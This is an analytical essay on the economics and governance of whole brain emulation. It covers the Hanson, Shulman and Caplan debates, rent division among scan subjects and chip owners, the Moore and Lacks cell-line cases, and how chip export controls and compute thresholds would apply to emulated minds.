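In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups even more tightly knit than Hanson's clans. He used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

His argument begins with the productivity of a rested mind. An operator could save a mind's state when it was fresh and concentrating well, start a new copy from that state for every short task, and delete each copy after up to an hour of work. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on suitable tasks, because no copy would work while tired. The same approach could improve training. Thousands or millions of copies would each try a different method of learning a skill, and the operator would start the next round from the best one and delete the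 others.

All this requires enormous numbers of copies to accept deletion. Copies that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would accept deletion. In a market where pay barely covers the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

Shulman thought that enough people would be willing. He cited a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He acknowledged that the question was about a person's successor, whereas a deleted worker would leave behind only other copies of the same original. He added that soldiers already risk their lives for a country, and that a person with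 such loyalties might do so repeatedly as a copy.

Superorganisms would also have political advantages. A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies that shared the same tested loyalties, and keep them loyal with the regular resets Shulman proposed in the 2008 debate. It might have one police officer for every resident. Shulman pointed out that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent dictatorship. Two hostile states could use the same method to enforce a treaty, regularly resetting joint inspection teams so that they carried no secrets home.

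He thought such a society might also be more willing to go to war. If a surprise attack would destroy an enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants, people who cared about their own lives would see it as a disaster, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses as soon as it had built new hardware.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, also on Overcoming Bias. He observed that successful species and organisations enforce loyalty in small groups such as bodies, teams and firms, but achieve much less of it across nations. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Resetting everyone to one saved version would also hold back innovation, because copies that adapted to different tasks could not merge what they learned. The single version that did best on average might do each job much worse than a specialist.

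Hanson thought that ordinary property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits more cheaply. An emulation could agree before copying that the new copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its costs. Clans would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from other clans. He accepted that workers in the same job would often be copies of one highly trained emulation, and so would cooperate a little better, but he saw no reason to think this would lead to a single group running the world.

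Hanson and Shulman largely agree on the practice itself, since Hanson also expects most emulations at any moment to be short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs". They disagree about how much loyalty it requires and how widely that loyalty would spread. Hanson's evidence comes from groups whose members differ in genes or upbringing, whereas copies would share both. His point about innovation is stronger, because every reset erases what the copy has learned. But the loss would be small in jobs that change little from day to day, such as guarding a building or watching a data feed. Shulman's argument is therefore more convincing for police and inspectors, whose jobs matter most for control, than for the whole economy.

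### Caplan's docile workers

In his main objection, Caplan asked why employers who copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain. In another post on Econlib, he argued that employers would have a financial reason to do so, because the owner of a docile slave does not have to spend anything on threats and punishment. He thought emulations would start out as slaves because few people would see them as human, and living people would decide which brains to copy and under what conditions.

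Hanson also thinks copying would make coercion more effective. On Econlib, he described an employer who makes a few dozen copies of a worker, gives them extreme incentives and records what they achieve. The employer then knows what every other copy can do, and can punish any that falls short.

Caplan thinks this undermines most of *The Age of Em*, because Hanson predicts emulations' behavior from how people behave now. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan estimated that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if he was right about docility. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan scored them as 80% wrong. Hanson counted 63% from Caplan's list, and he attributed half of those errors to Caplan's assumption that emulations would be literally like robots.

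Hanson accepted that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people are today, but noted that people in the past also varied a great deal. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by comparison with modern people. He also argued that threats of pain motivate people only in routine physical work. Employers who want initiative, careful thought or persuasion use other methods, and the closest comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive. Slavery would bring little profit, since a free copy would already work for little more than the cost of its hardware.

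Hanson also replies that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or have to be killed against their will. But whoever holds the file afterwards could break a promise of decent treatment, and he warned in 1994 that a single stolen copy could lead to millions of illicit copies being tortured into working as slaves.

That essay is also closer to Caplan's position than the later replies are. Hanson predicted in it that investors would look for capable people with the "most extreme and pliable values", and that the population would soon consist mainly of those willing to work for the least. Both economists therefore expect employers to select for temperament as well as ability. Caplan's case is weakest where the work requires independent judgement. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists as a case where fear worked, but he accepts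 that Soviet and Nazi slaves normally had low productivity.

Selecting for docility would not necessarily reduce the number of templates. If one person in a thousand had enough ability, one in a thousand was docile enough, and the two traits were unrelated, about 8,000 living people would have both. That is enough to supply Hanson's thousand templates, and because these people would be less likely to refuse orders, whoever ran them would have more control.

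### What would raise the number of templates

Hanson noted in 1994 that copies of one person would think more alike than different people do, which could be a disadvantage in creative trades, although a large group of standardised workers might earn a better reputation in a field like contract law. In the book he expects teams to combine people of similar age who think in different ways. One team of five people from five clans can be copied a million times, so this variety requires scanning few additional people. Tweaks reduce the need for scans further. If each of a thousand tweaks worked on each of a thousand people, employers could choose from a million variants without another scan.

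Identical copies would also share their weaknesses. If each template had a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that made all its copies fail under the same kind of stress, a police force made from one person would have a 1% chance of collapsing all at once. A force made from ten people in equal numbers would have about a 10% chance of losing at least a tenth of its officers, but almost no chance of losing all of them. The average loss would be the same in both cases. Somebody with a stolen copy could also rehearse a fraud on it until they found a version that worked, then use it on every other copy of that person. Anyone running critical systems would want several templates for each job, though ten would provide most of the protection.

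Law could have a much larger effect. If a government limited the number of copies per person, the total could not exceed

running copies = templates × copies allowed per template

A billion copies would require 1,000 templates if each could be copied at most a million times, and 100,000 if each could be copied at most 10,000 times. Scanning 100,000 templates at ten a year would take 10,000 years, so a strict limit would make scanning the scarce input however much hardware there was. Hanson thinks only strong global coordination, backed by surveillance, could enforce such limits. Shulman expected countries that restricted emulation to fall behind and then abandon their restrictions. In 1994 Hanson preferred a tax on emulations and copies, with the money going to people who lost out. The tax would reduce the number of copies but give employers no reason to use more templates.

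People who paid for their own scans would add the most templates. Hanson suggested that somebody who became an emulation and refused to be copied could live on investments and be effectively immortal. These customers would not have to be good at any job, and nor would cryonics patients, whose bodies or heads companies freeze after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson thought many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains.

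Thousands of these people would hardly change the makeup of Hanson's population. If 8,000 customers each ran one copy alongside a trillion workers, nine in ten templates would be customers or patients, but they would account for fewer than one copy in 100 million. If AI did the ordinary work instead, the trillion workers would not exist, and most emulations might be people who had paid for themselves. Even in Hanson's economy, a customer with a single copy could be powerful, because they might own the data centres that ran millions of the workers.

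## How income would divide among scan subjects, scanner owners and hardware owners

A copy of a very able worker might do work worth ten times what its hardware costs. The difference could go to the scanned person's heirs, the company that made the scan, the holder of the scan file, the owners of the chips, the copies themselves or the employers who hire them. Who gets it depends mainly on which of them would be hardest to replace.

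### Hanson's wage rule

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a rule for what emulations would earn once factories could build computers for them quickly. Pay for each type of job would fall to

pay = hardware cost + training cost / number of trained copies + the extra payoff it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job

The hardware cost covers renting and running the computer. Training, like scanning, is a one-time cost, so each copy's share shrinks as the number of copies grows. The last term is included because nobody will prepare a second worker for a job if competition would immediately push the price down to the hardware cost.

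In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson argues that copying would remove most of the extra pay that smart or healthy workers get today, because even the most skilled emulation could be as plentiful as any other. Jobs that need more training would still pay more, but only slightly. If training a lawyer cost $1 million more than training a janitor, and 10,000 copies each used that training for 20,000 hours, the lawyer's time would cost half a cent more per hour. Hanson expects employers to respond by hiring more lawyers and fewer janitors.

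According to the abstract of Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines might at first do only a few jobs and raise human wages by making people more productive. Wages could fall later, when machines do most jobs.

### Dividing $45 an hour

As an illustration, suppose that an hour of some kind of work is worth $50 to employers and the hardware for one copy costs $5 an hour. Scanning a suitable person costs $1 billion, and each copy works 2,000 hours a year for ten years. Ignoring interest,

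scan cost per hour = $1 billion / (number of copies × 20,000 hours)

With 1,000 copies, the scan adds $50 to the cost of each hour, which brings the total to $55, so the owner loses money. The owner breaks even at about 1,100 copies. With a million copies, the scan adds 5 cents an hour, or about 8 cents with interest at 10% a year.

A million copies would therefore each produce about $45 an hour above the cost of their hardware, or $90 billion a year in total. The table shows who would receive this money under different arrangements, before subtracting the cost of the scan. Rent means income above what is needed to keep an input in use.

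| Arrangement | Price of an hour's work | Rent to template owners | Rent to chip owners | Saving for employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template with one owner | $50 | $45 | none | none |
| Two equal templates with different owners | about $5 | almost none | none | about $45 |
| Best template has a rival 10% less productive | $5.56 | $0.56 | none | $44.44 |
| Chip cartel, two equal templates | $50 | almost none | $45 | none |
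| Chip cartel, rival 10% less productive | $50 | $5 | $40 | none |

With two equal templates, each owner gains by undercutting the other at any price above $5, because both have already paid for their scans. If they shared the market equally, they would need another 10 cents an hour to recover the cost of the scans. A second company that feared a price war might never pay for its scan, and the first would then keep its $45.

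A rival who is 10% less productive takes about 67 minutes to do an hour's work, so the hardware for that work costs $5.56. The better template's owner can charge just under that price, which leaves about 56 cents an hour after hardware costs. That comes to $1.1 billion a year, enough to pay for the scan in 11 months. The rival's copies limit the price even if none are running, as long as somebody could start them.

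Some rival emulations might be free to copy. Hanson told io9 that most emulations would guard against theft, but some would offer themselves as "open source" workers. If one of these were 10% less productive than the best worker in an occupation, the best template's rent would fall from $45 an hour to 56 cents.

In the last two rows, chip owners agree to supply hardware for only a million copies, although employers could use more. The owners of two equal templates bid against each other for the chips until the hardware costs $50 an hour, and the chip owners receive all the rent. If one template is 10% less productive, its owner can bid at most $45 an hour, so the better template's owner can get the chips for that price and keep $5 an hour. The same advantage was worth 56 cents when chips were plentiful, so scarce chips make small differences between people more valuable.

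If one company owned the only suitable template and a cartel controlled the chips, they would have to bargain over the $45. The cartel would probably be in the stronger position if AI companies also wanted the chips.

The example fixes the number of copies at a million, but the owner of a unique template would decide how many to run. Suppose the value of an hour's work falls steadily as more copies are hired, from $95 for the first copy to $50 for the millionth and $5 for the two-millionth. The owner earns most by running one million copies and charging $50 an hour. Running 1.5 million would lower the price to $27.50 and reduce the total rent by a quarter. Under competition, two million copies would run at $5 an hour.

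Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, to control prices. Shulman later applied the same reasoning to improved emulations. If an improved worker copied itself as often as it could, its wages would soon fall to subsistence and it would capture little of the value of the improvement. A group of copies with the same stable aims could limit its own numbers and keep the profit, without relying on patents or copyright.

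### What a scanning plant could charge

Competition among several scanning plants would keep the fee close to the cost of the scan, but a single plant could charge much more. In the example, a template 10% better than its nearest rival earns $11.1 billion in rent over ten years, so a customer might pay almost that much for a scan that costs the plant $1 billion.

If the plant's owner later scanned an equally good worker for another company, the first customer's rent would almost disappear. Customers would therefore demand exclusive rights in their occupation, and the owner would have a reason to sell only one template per occupation. The owner might earn more by keeping the scan files and renting out the copies. This income would continue even after other companies had built plants, as long as none of them had scanned anyone as good.

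Hanson (2000) argued in a mailing-list post, *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, that emulated workers would become profitable well before most people could afford to emulate themselves without destroying their brains. He therefore expected companies to pay for the first scans and own the templates that had a head start. He accepted that the result would be more equal if the price dropped suddenly, for example from $100 billion for a destructive scan to $1,000 for a harmless one, but he thought costs would probably fall more gradually.

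Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, doubted that anyone would have a use for 15,000 copies of one accountant if the skills needed kept changing. Hanson replied that a copy could be worth as much as a person without learning faster than one. But how quickly skills go out of date would affect how income is divided. If they last two years instead of ten, the owner has a fifth as long to recover the cost of training, and a plant that can scan someone with the new skills has more to sell.

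### What the scanned person could ask for

A scan subject can bargain only before the scan, and how much they could ask for depends on how much better they are than the next person willing to be scanned.

Suppose an existing template is available at hardware cost, and a newcomer would be more productive. If the existing template is 1% less productive than the newcomer, the newcomer's copies earn about $1 billion in rent over ten years, just enough to pay for the scan. A 2% gap leaves about $1 billion after the scan, and a 10% gap leaves about $10 billion, which the newcomer would have to divide with the plant and whoever financed the project. If an equally good candidate were willing to be scanned for less, the newcomer could get little more than that candidate would accept.

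There would probably be many candidates for scanning. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Hanson (2012) imagined companies selecting a few hundred people from about seven billion, so suitable people could far outnumber the places.

A scan subject with some bargaining power could ask for a lump sum or a royalty on each hour of work. A lump sum paid to the family before the scan is the safest, because nobody has to enforce it later. A royalty could bring in much more, but competition limits it. If the nearest rival were 10% less productive, a royalty of 40 cents an hour on a million copies, each working 2,000 hours a year, would pay the heirs $800 million a year, but at 60 cents employers would switch to the rival.

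The person could also ask the company to keep one copy running that never has to work. At $5 an hour, running it continuously would cost $43,800 a year, which a million working copies could cover with about two thousandths of a cent from each hour of work. This might matter more to the person than money. But the person would have to trust the company, or appoint a trustee with the right to inspect its computers and sue the company.

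After the scan, only the copies can refuse to work, and because they start out the same, many of them may reject the same offer. If they all refused, the scan file would be worthless to its holder, unless repeated restarts led to an offer they accepted.

### John Moore and Henrietta Lacks

Something similar has already happened to people whose cells turned out to be valuable and easy to reproduce. Surgeons at the UCLA Medical Center removed John Moore's spleen in 1976 to treat his leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, had already arranged to use part of it for research but did not tell him. Moore then travelled from Seattle to give further samples until 1983. When he asked whether his cells had any commercial value, Golde and his colleagues said no.

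By August 1979 Golde had developed Moore's white blood cells into a cell line, a culture that can reproduce indefinitely. The university received a patent on it in 1984. Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in Genetics Institute, a biotechnology company, which also agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. The drug company Sandoz later added $110,000, but Moore received nothing. This account comes from Moore's complaint, which the judges assumed to be true when they decided whether he had a case.

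In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the majority of the Supreme Court of California allowed Moore to sue his doctor, Golde, for concealing his own research and financial interests. But Moore could not sue for the taking of his property, so he had no claim to a share of the profits as an owner. Laboratories routinely copied and shared cell lines, and the majority worried that if patients still owned their cells, researchers who knew nothing about the missing consent could be sued for using them. A court might have the same worry about companies that had bought copies of an emulation in good faith.

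Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting, argued that the majority's remedy let a patient refuse commercial use of his cells but did not let him permit it in return for a share of the profits. He also thought that most patients who sued under this remedy would lose, because they would have to prove that a reasonable person who knew about the research would have refused the treatment. Few juries would believe that about Moore's operation, which had probably prolonged his life. The remedy was also aimed at the doctor, so the companies that profited might escape liability.

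A healthy person considering a scan would be in a better position than Moore, since they could refuse without risking their health. A dying person might see the scan as their only chance of survival and accept almost any terms.

One of the majority's arguments would be hard to apply to an emulation. Moore's side compared his claim with cases in which people had won control over the commercial use of their name or face. The majority answered that the proteins made with Moore's cells are the same in everyone, so they were not a likeness of him. An emulation, however, is valuable because it reproduces one particular person. But the majority also held that the cell line was legally distinct from the cells in Moore's body because it was a product of the researchers' work, and a company could make the same argument about a scan file.

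Owning the cells might not have made Moore rich anyway. They were useful because they produced unusually large amounts of certain proteins, but a 1983 paper that Golde co-wrote reported that a virus caused this and that infecting normal cells had the same effect. Once other laboratories could make a substitute, they had less reason to pay for Moore's cells, just as employers would pay little extra for one template if another were equally good.

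Henrietta Lacks's family has done better, but only after a long wait. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her tumour without her knowledge. She died that year at 31, and her cells became the first human cell line to grow indefinitely in the laboratory. Researchers used them to develop the polio vaccine. The hospital says it never sold or profited from them, but according to Black Enterprise's *Henrietta Lacks Estate Wins Settlement Against Novartis*, companies and research institutions have obtained thousands of patents that use the cell line.

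Henrietta Lacks' estate reached its first settlement, with the equipment maker Thermo Fisher, in 2023. Its lawyers argued that the company had unjustly enriched itself by selling products long after the cells' origin was widely known. Unlike the claim that failed in Moore's case, this argument does not depend on treating the cells as stolen property. WTOP News' *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks’ estate over use of her ‘stolen’ cells* (2026) reports a second settlement, with the drug company Novartis. The estate had sought all of Novartis's net profits from its commercial use of the cells. The terms of both settlements are secret, and cases against Ultragenyx and Viatris continue.

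The heirs of a scanned person might use the same argument against companies that knew a file had been made or copied without consent. But the Lacks family waited 72 years for its first settlement. If emulations learned and worked at the speeds Hanson expects, a template could stop earning rent long before a court heard the case.

### If copies owned themselves

Hanson pointed out to io9 that supply and demand determine the price of work but not who owns the worker. He argued that low wages would make slavery unprofitable. By the same reasoning, high wages could make it profitable, and he added that high wages were what had attracted slave owners.

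In the example, the incentive to own copies depends on how many templates there are. With two equal templates, a free copy earns about $5 an hour and spends it all on hardware, so an owner would gain almost nothing. With only one template, each copy earns its owner $90,000 a year. Laws against owning copies would therefore face the most resistance in the early years, when few people had been scanned.

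Freedom alone would not make the copies rich. Even if they all came from the only suitable template, competition among them would pass the $45 to employers, unless the clan agreed to limit the number of copies and enforced the limit against members who wanted to make more.

James Hughes, a critic of Hanson's 1994 essay, took it to predict that a few successful emulations would rule over an enormous population working for subsistence wages. In a reply published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, Hanson said he had discussed inequality in the number of copies of each person, but not inequality of wealth among emulations. On the figures above, wealth inequality could be large. A clan that limited its numbers and had no close rival could earn $45 an hour above its costs, while clans with equal rivals would earn almost nothing above theirs.

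Subsistence pay would also leave little money for leisure. Hanson compared a copy that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen with one that works for eight hours and then ends. The copy that ends needs a third as much hardware time per hour of work. If hardware costs $5 an hour, the copy that rests must earn $15 for each hour it works, and it will lose its job to copies that charge $5.

Hanson described a way around this in his 2012 talk. A plumber makes a thousand copies each morning, and each does a two-hour job. All but one then end, and the remaining copy has the other 22 hours of the day off before being copied again the next morning. The copies do 2,000 hours of work and use 2,022 hours of hardware, so the leisure adds only about 1% to the hardware cost. The surviving copy remembers working only two hours a day, although nearly all the copies' combined time goes on work.

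Living people could also take a share of the copies' income by lending them money for their hardware. Hanson argued in 1994 that most people would become richer if they owned shares in the lenders and a large enough part of the copies' wages went to loan repayments. He noted that, if each copy counts as a person, his proposed tax on copies would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

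### Why high chip prices would not last

In the example with a chip cartel, hardware that costs $5 an hour rents for $50. Anyone who could make more chips would want to, and each new chip would push the rent down. Economists call such income quasi-rent because it lasts only until supply catches up.

If the value of work falls as copies are added, as in the earlier example, doubling the copies from one million to two million would bring the price back to $5. *AI 2027* forecasts that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.5-fold during 2027. At that pace the number of chips would double in about nine months, and the rent would disappear unless demand had also grown.

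Members of a cartel would also be tempted to supply more hardware than they had agreed to. Suppose ten companies each supply hardware for 100,000 copies, and one of them secretly supplies 10% more. The price of an hour of work falls by only 45 cents, and that company gains about $400,000 for every hour the copies work, while the other nine together lose slightly more. The nine could stop this only if they could see how many chips each company was making or if a government enforced the limit.

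A rise in chip prices caused by a sudden breakthrough would also be temporary. But chip owners who collected $90 billion a year in rent for two years would receive $180 billion, enough to pay for 180 scans at the example's price. They could use the money to buy templates or build the next generation of chip plants, which could turn a short-lived advantage in one input into a longer one in another.

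An advantage in templates could last longer than one in chips. A new chip does the same work as an old one, so rivals can reduce chip owners' rent by building more. A new scan reduces the rent on an existing template only if the person scanned is about as good. But a leaked template file can be copied in days, while a chip owner who loses one chip still has the rest.

### Chip plants, energy and land

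Even if chips were plentiful, something needed to make or run them might be scarce. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the general argument that if production depends on a scarce input that investment cannot quickly expand, each additional worker adds less to output, and wages fall.

A standard formula from economics gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose

output = copies^0.7 × scarce input^0.3

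so that in a competitive economy the owners of the scarce input receive 30% of all income. If the number of copies doubles and the scarce input does not, output rises by 62%, but output per copy falls by 19%. With a thousand times as many copies, output per copy is an eighth of what it was, and the owners' income is 126 times higher. The 30% share is an assumption, but the pattern is the same with other shares. Pay per copy falls until it just covers the cost of running one more, and the owners of the scarce input collect a growing total.

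Chip plants are the least likely of the three to stay scarce. New ones take years to build, so their owners could earn high profits for longer than companies that only bought chips. But anyone with the money and know-how can build one. If the economy doubled every month or so, as Hanson expects, a shortage of plants could hardly last through many doublings.

Energy could matter more, since Hanson expects emulations in his scenario to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. In the example, energy and cooling would take $2.50 of the $5. On today's chips, electricity makes up less than 3% of djbinder's estimate of $40,000 an hour for one copy. Power companies would therefore gain more as chips became cheaper, particularly if power stations took longer to build than chips. Their rent would shrink as new stations opened, except where fuel, permits or cooling water limited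 how many could be built.

Land is the hardest to expand, because a good location can't be manufactured. In his 2012 talk, Hanson explained that location would matter to fast emulations because they could meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay only if they were close enough for light-speed signals to pass between them quickly. At 16 times human speed, they would have to be within about 1,000 kilometres of one another, and at 256 times, within about 60. *The Age of Em* gives 15 kilometres for emulations at a thousand times human speed, and a circle with that radius covers about 700 square kilometres. Hanson expects the fastest emulations to pay extra for sites near the centre of a few dense cities.

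At djbinder's limit of five times human speed, by contrast, the same reasoning allows a distance of more than 3,000 kilometres, so data centres could be spread over a continent and the owners of central sites could charge little extra. Landowners' share of the income would therefore depend on how fast emulations could run.

Hanson expects living people to live on investments, including land as well as shares. In an economy that doubled every week, even a small sum would soon be enough. He compares these people to today's pensioners, whose savings younger workers don't seize, partly because doing so would threaten everyone else's property. The comparison assumes that emulations would rely on the same property laws as people, and it doesn't apply to people with no savings. Dourado, in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, reads Hanson's scenario as one in which anyone who does not own capital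 lives at subsistence, though he thinks people's behaviour might change this.

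## Chip export controls and computing thresholds applied to emulation

Competition would gradually reduce what chip owners could charge for running emulations, but governments can restrict the supply of chips by law, and some already do. Officials wrote the current rules with AI in mind. Some of these rules would already cover emulations, but others would hardly apply to them.

### Why governments regulate chips

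Compute governance means steering what people do with computers by controlling, counting or monitoring advanced chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models:

- Large AI projects are detectable, because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power.
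- Sellers can withhold chips, which are physical objects, whereas files are easy to pass on.
- Officials can measure and verify computing power.
- A small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips, including their design and fabrication.

On the central estimate of 20,000 H100s per copy, all four reasons apply to emulation too, but the policies that Sastry and colleagues discuss would not work equally well. With an international chip register, regulators could calculate the maximum number of real-time copies by dividing the number of registered H100s by 20,000. A rule requiring cloud companies to report only the computing their customers use for training would not cover emulations, because operators run them without training them.

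A physical limit on the connections between chips would affect emulation far more than most AI. One instance of a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 chips, so a rule that let no more than a few hundred chips work closely together would not affect most everyday use of AI. A full emulation spreads one brain over 20,000 chips that constantly exchange signals, so under such a rule it could not run as fast as a living brain.

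Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these policies are desirable, but they recommend excluding small-scale computing and non-AI computing from any controls. Whether an emulation counts as AI is unclear, and the largest brain simulations so far ran on scientific supercomputers. A government that adopted this recommendation would have to decide whether to treat emulated people as AI systems or as scientific calculations. If it treated them as scientific calculations, the controls would not apply.

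### What American export controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. It classifies them mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main category starts at a TPP of 4,800. An H100 chip has a TPP of about 16,000.

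Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that, until recently, exporters needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to send chips anywhere in the world for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for certain exports to China with case-by-case review. The conditions include adequate security at the buyer and independent testing of the chips in the United States.

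In November 2026 the bureau extended the controls from selling chips to renting them. BIS (2026) said that cloud computing increasingly let people use advanced American chips from countries that could not import them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to a company from the restricted countries. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

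Data centres that pool their computing count as one site. The licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that starts providing this much computing to a restricted company needs a licence even if the original export was legal.

One real-time emulation on 20,000 H100s would use 27 times the threshold. A Chinese company would therefore need BIS approval to have even one copy running in an overseas data centre full of American chips. The rule would apply without mentioning emulation, because the threshold depends on the amount of computing and the location of the customer's headquarters. BIS wrote it for computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced AI models, so it would apply even though an emulation involves no training. Holland &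 Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exemption for software used only to recommend products or content, but no emulation would qualify.

The nationality of the emulated person makes no difference. The new rule would cover a copy of an American working for a Chinese company, but not a copy of a Chinese citizen working for an American company.

Export controls affect where emulations run much more than how many there are. Suppose BIS blocked the sale of 2 million H100s to one country and buyers elsewhere took them. The capacity for 100 copies would move from the first country to the others, and the world total would fall only if the lost sales led manufacturers to make fewer chips. No American rule limits how many emulations an American company could run in the United States.

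TPP is also a poor measure of how many emulations a chip can support. The H100 and its successor, the H200, have the same TPP, but the H200 holds 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 only 80. Since memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, one that kept all its synapses would take about 44,000 H100s or 25,000 H200s. TPP also measures how fast a chip multiplies large blocks of numbers, which is of little use to an emulation. A government that wanted to ration emulations would do better to count memory. BIS has a separate entry for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI chips, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new data-centre control does not cover it.

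### Bills before Congress

Congress is considering stricter controls. In November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included three such measures (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to keep all three in the final version, but Congress had not yet passed it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

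The first, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require tracking or an inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The draft's options are inspections, company statements, and signals that reveal a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where Nvidia's processors are.

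Officials could use chip tracking to work out the maximum number of emulations each site could run. A data centre with 60,000 H100s could run at most three in real time. But officials could not tell from the chips' locations whether they were running emulations, or whose emulations they were.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell series, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that an earlier House version would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. The ban would probably end long before anyone could emulate a person, but the licensing and tracking arrangements might last longer, and a later government could apply them to emulations.

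The Match Act could affect emulation for longer, because it concerns the machines that make chips. Under the act, the United States would first negotiate with its allies and then restrict their companies' sales to China. A country that could not buy the equipment would build chip factories more slowly, so it would have fewer copies, and they would cost more to run.

A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, is separate from the defence package. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed it in January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled equipment when that access could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Of the four bills, it comes closest to requiring a licence to run an emulation, since most emulations would probably run on rented hardware.

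### Thresholds that count training

Other laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in both California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

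These totals are a rough guide to how capable a model will be. They don't work for an emulation, whose abilities come from the scanned person's life. Running one is continuous work:

operations per year = FLOP/s × 31.6 million seconds

At 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, one real-time copy uses about 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations a year. This equals or exceeds the European threshold, though none of it is training. A thousand copies would use 10²⁶ operations in one to four days.

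Some other parts of an emulation project might count as training.

| Activity | Operations | Would it count as training? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the neurons in one human scan | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Probably not, though the result is a working model |
| Running one copy for a year | 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Putting one copy through five years of job training | 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Unclear |
| Running one copy for a year to produce data for a distilled version | 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ | Probably, in the European Union |

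The first row assumes 30 to 3,000 years of work by one H100, at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The third row is difficult because California counts fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) towards its total. If an emulated accountant spends five years learning tax law, the connections in a computer model change, so a regulator could call this fine-tuning, while her employer could argue that it is studying.

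In the last row, the full emulation produces the data for distillation, and the AI Act's introductory text counts the computation used to produce synthetic data toward the training total. A distilled copy might therefore fall under the European rules while the much larger emulation it imitates does not.

Legislators could count the operations used for running as well as training, but a cumulative total would treat one retired emulation like a company with a large workforce. The retired emulation would use 10²⁶ operations in three to ten years, as many as a thousand working emulations use in a few days. The count would also depend on the software. A simple program that updates every synapse at every step needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year, to run the same person with the same thoughts.

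A threshold based on computing capacity would make more sense, since capacity determines how many copies can run at once. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included one, requiring companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size, roughly 100,000 H100s, could run five emulations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

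The European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk, and it may consider the model's number of parameters and users. It would first have to treat an emulation as a general-purpose AI model, which is open to interpretation. California's law would be harder to apply because it covers only models that a developer has trained on a broad set of data, and one person's brain scan hardly fits that description.

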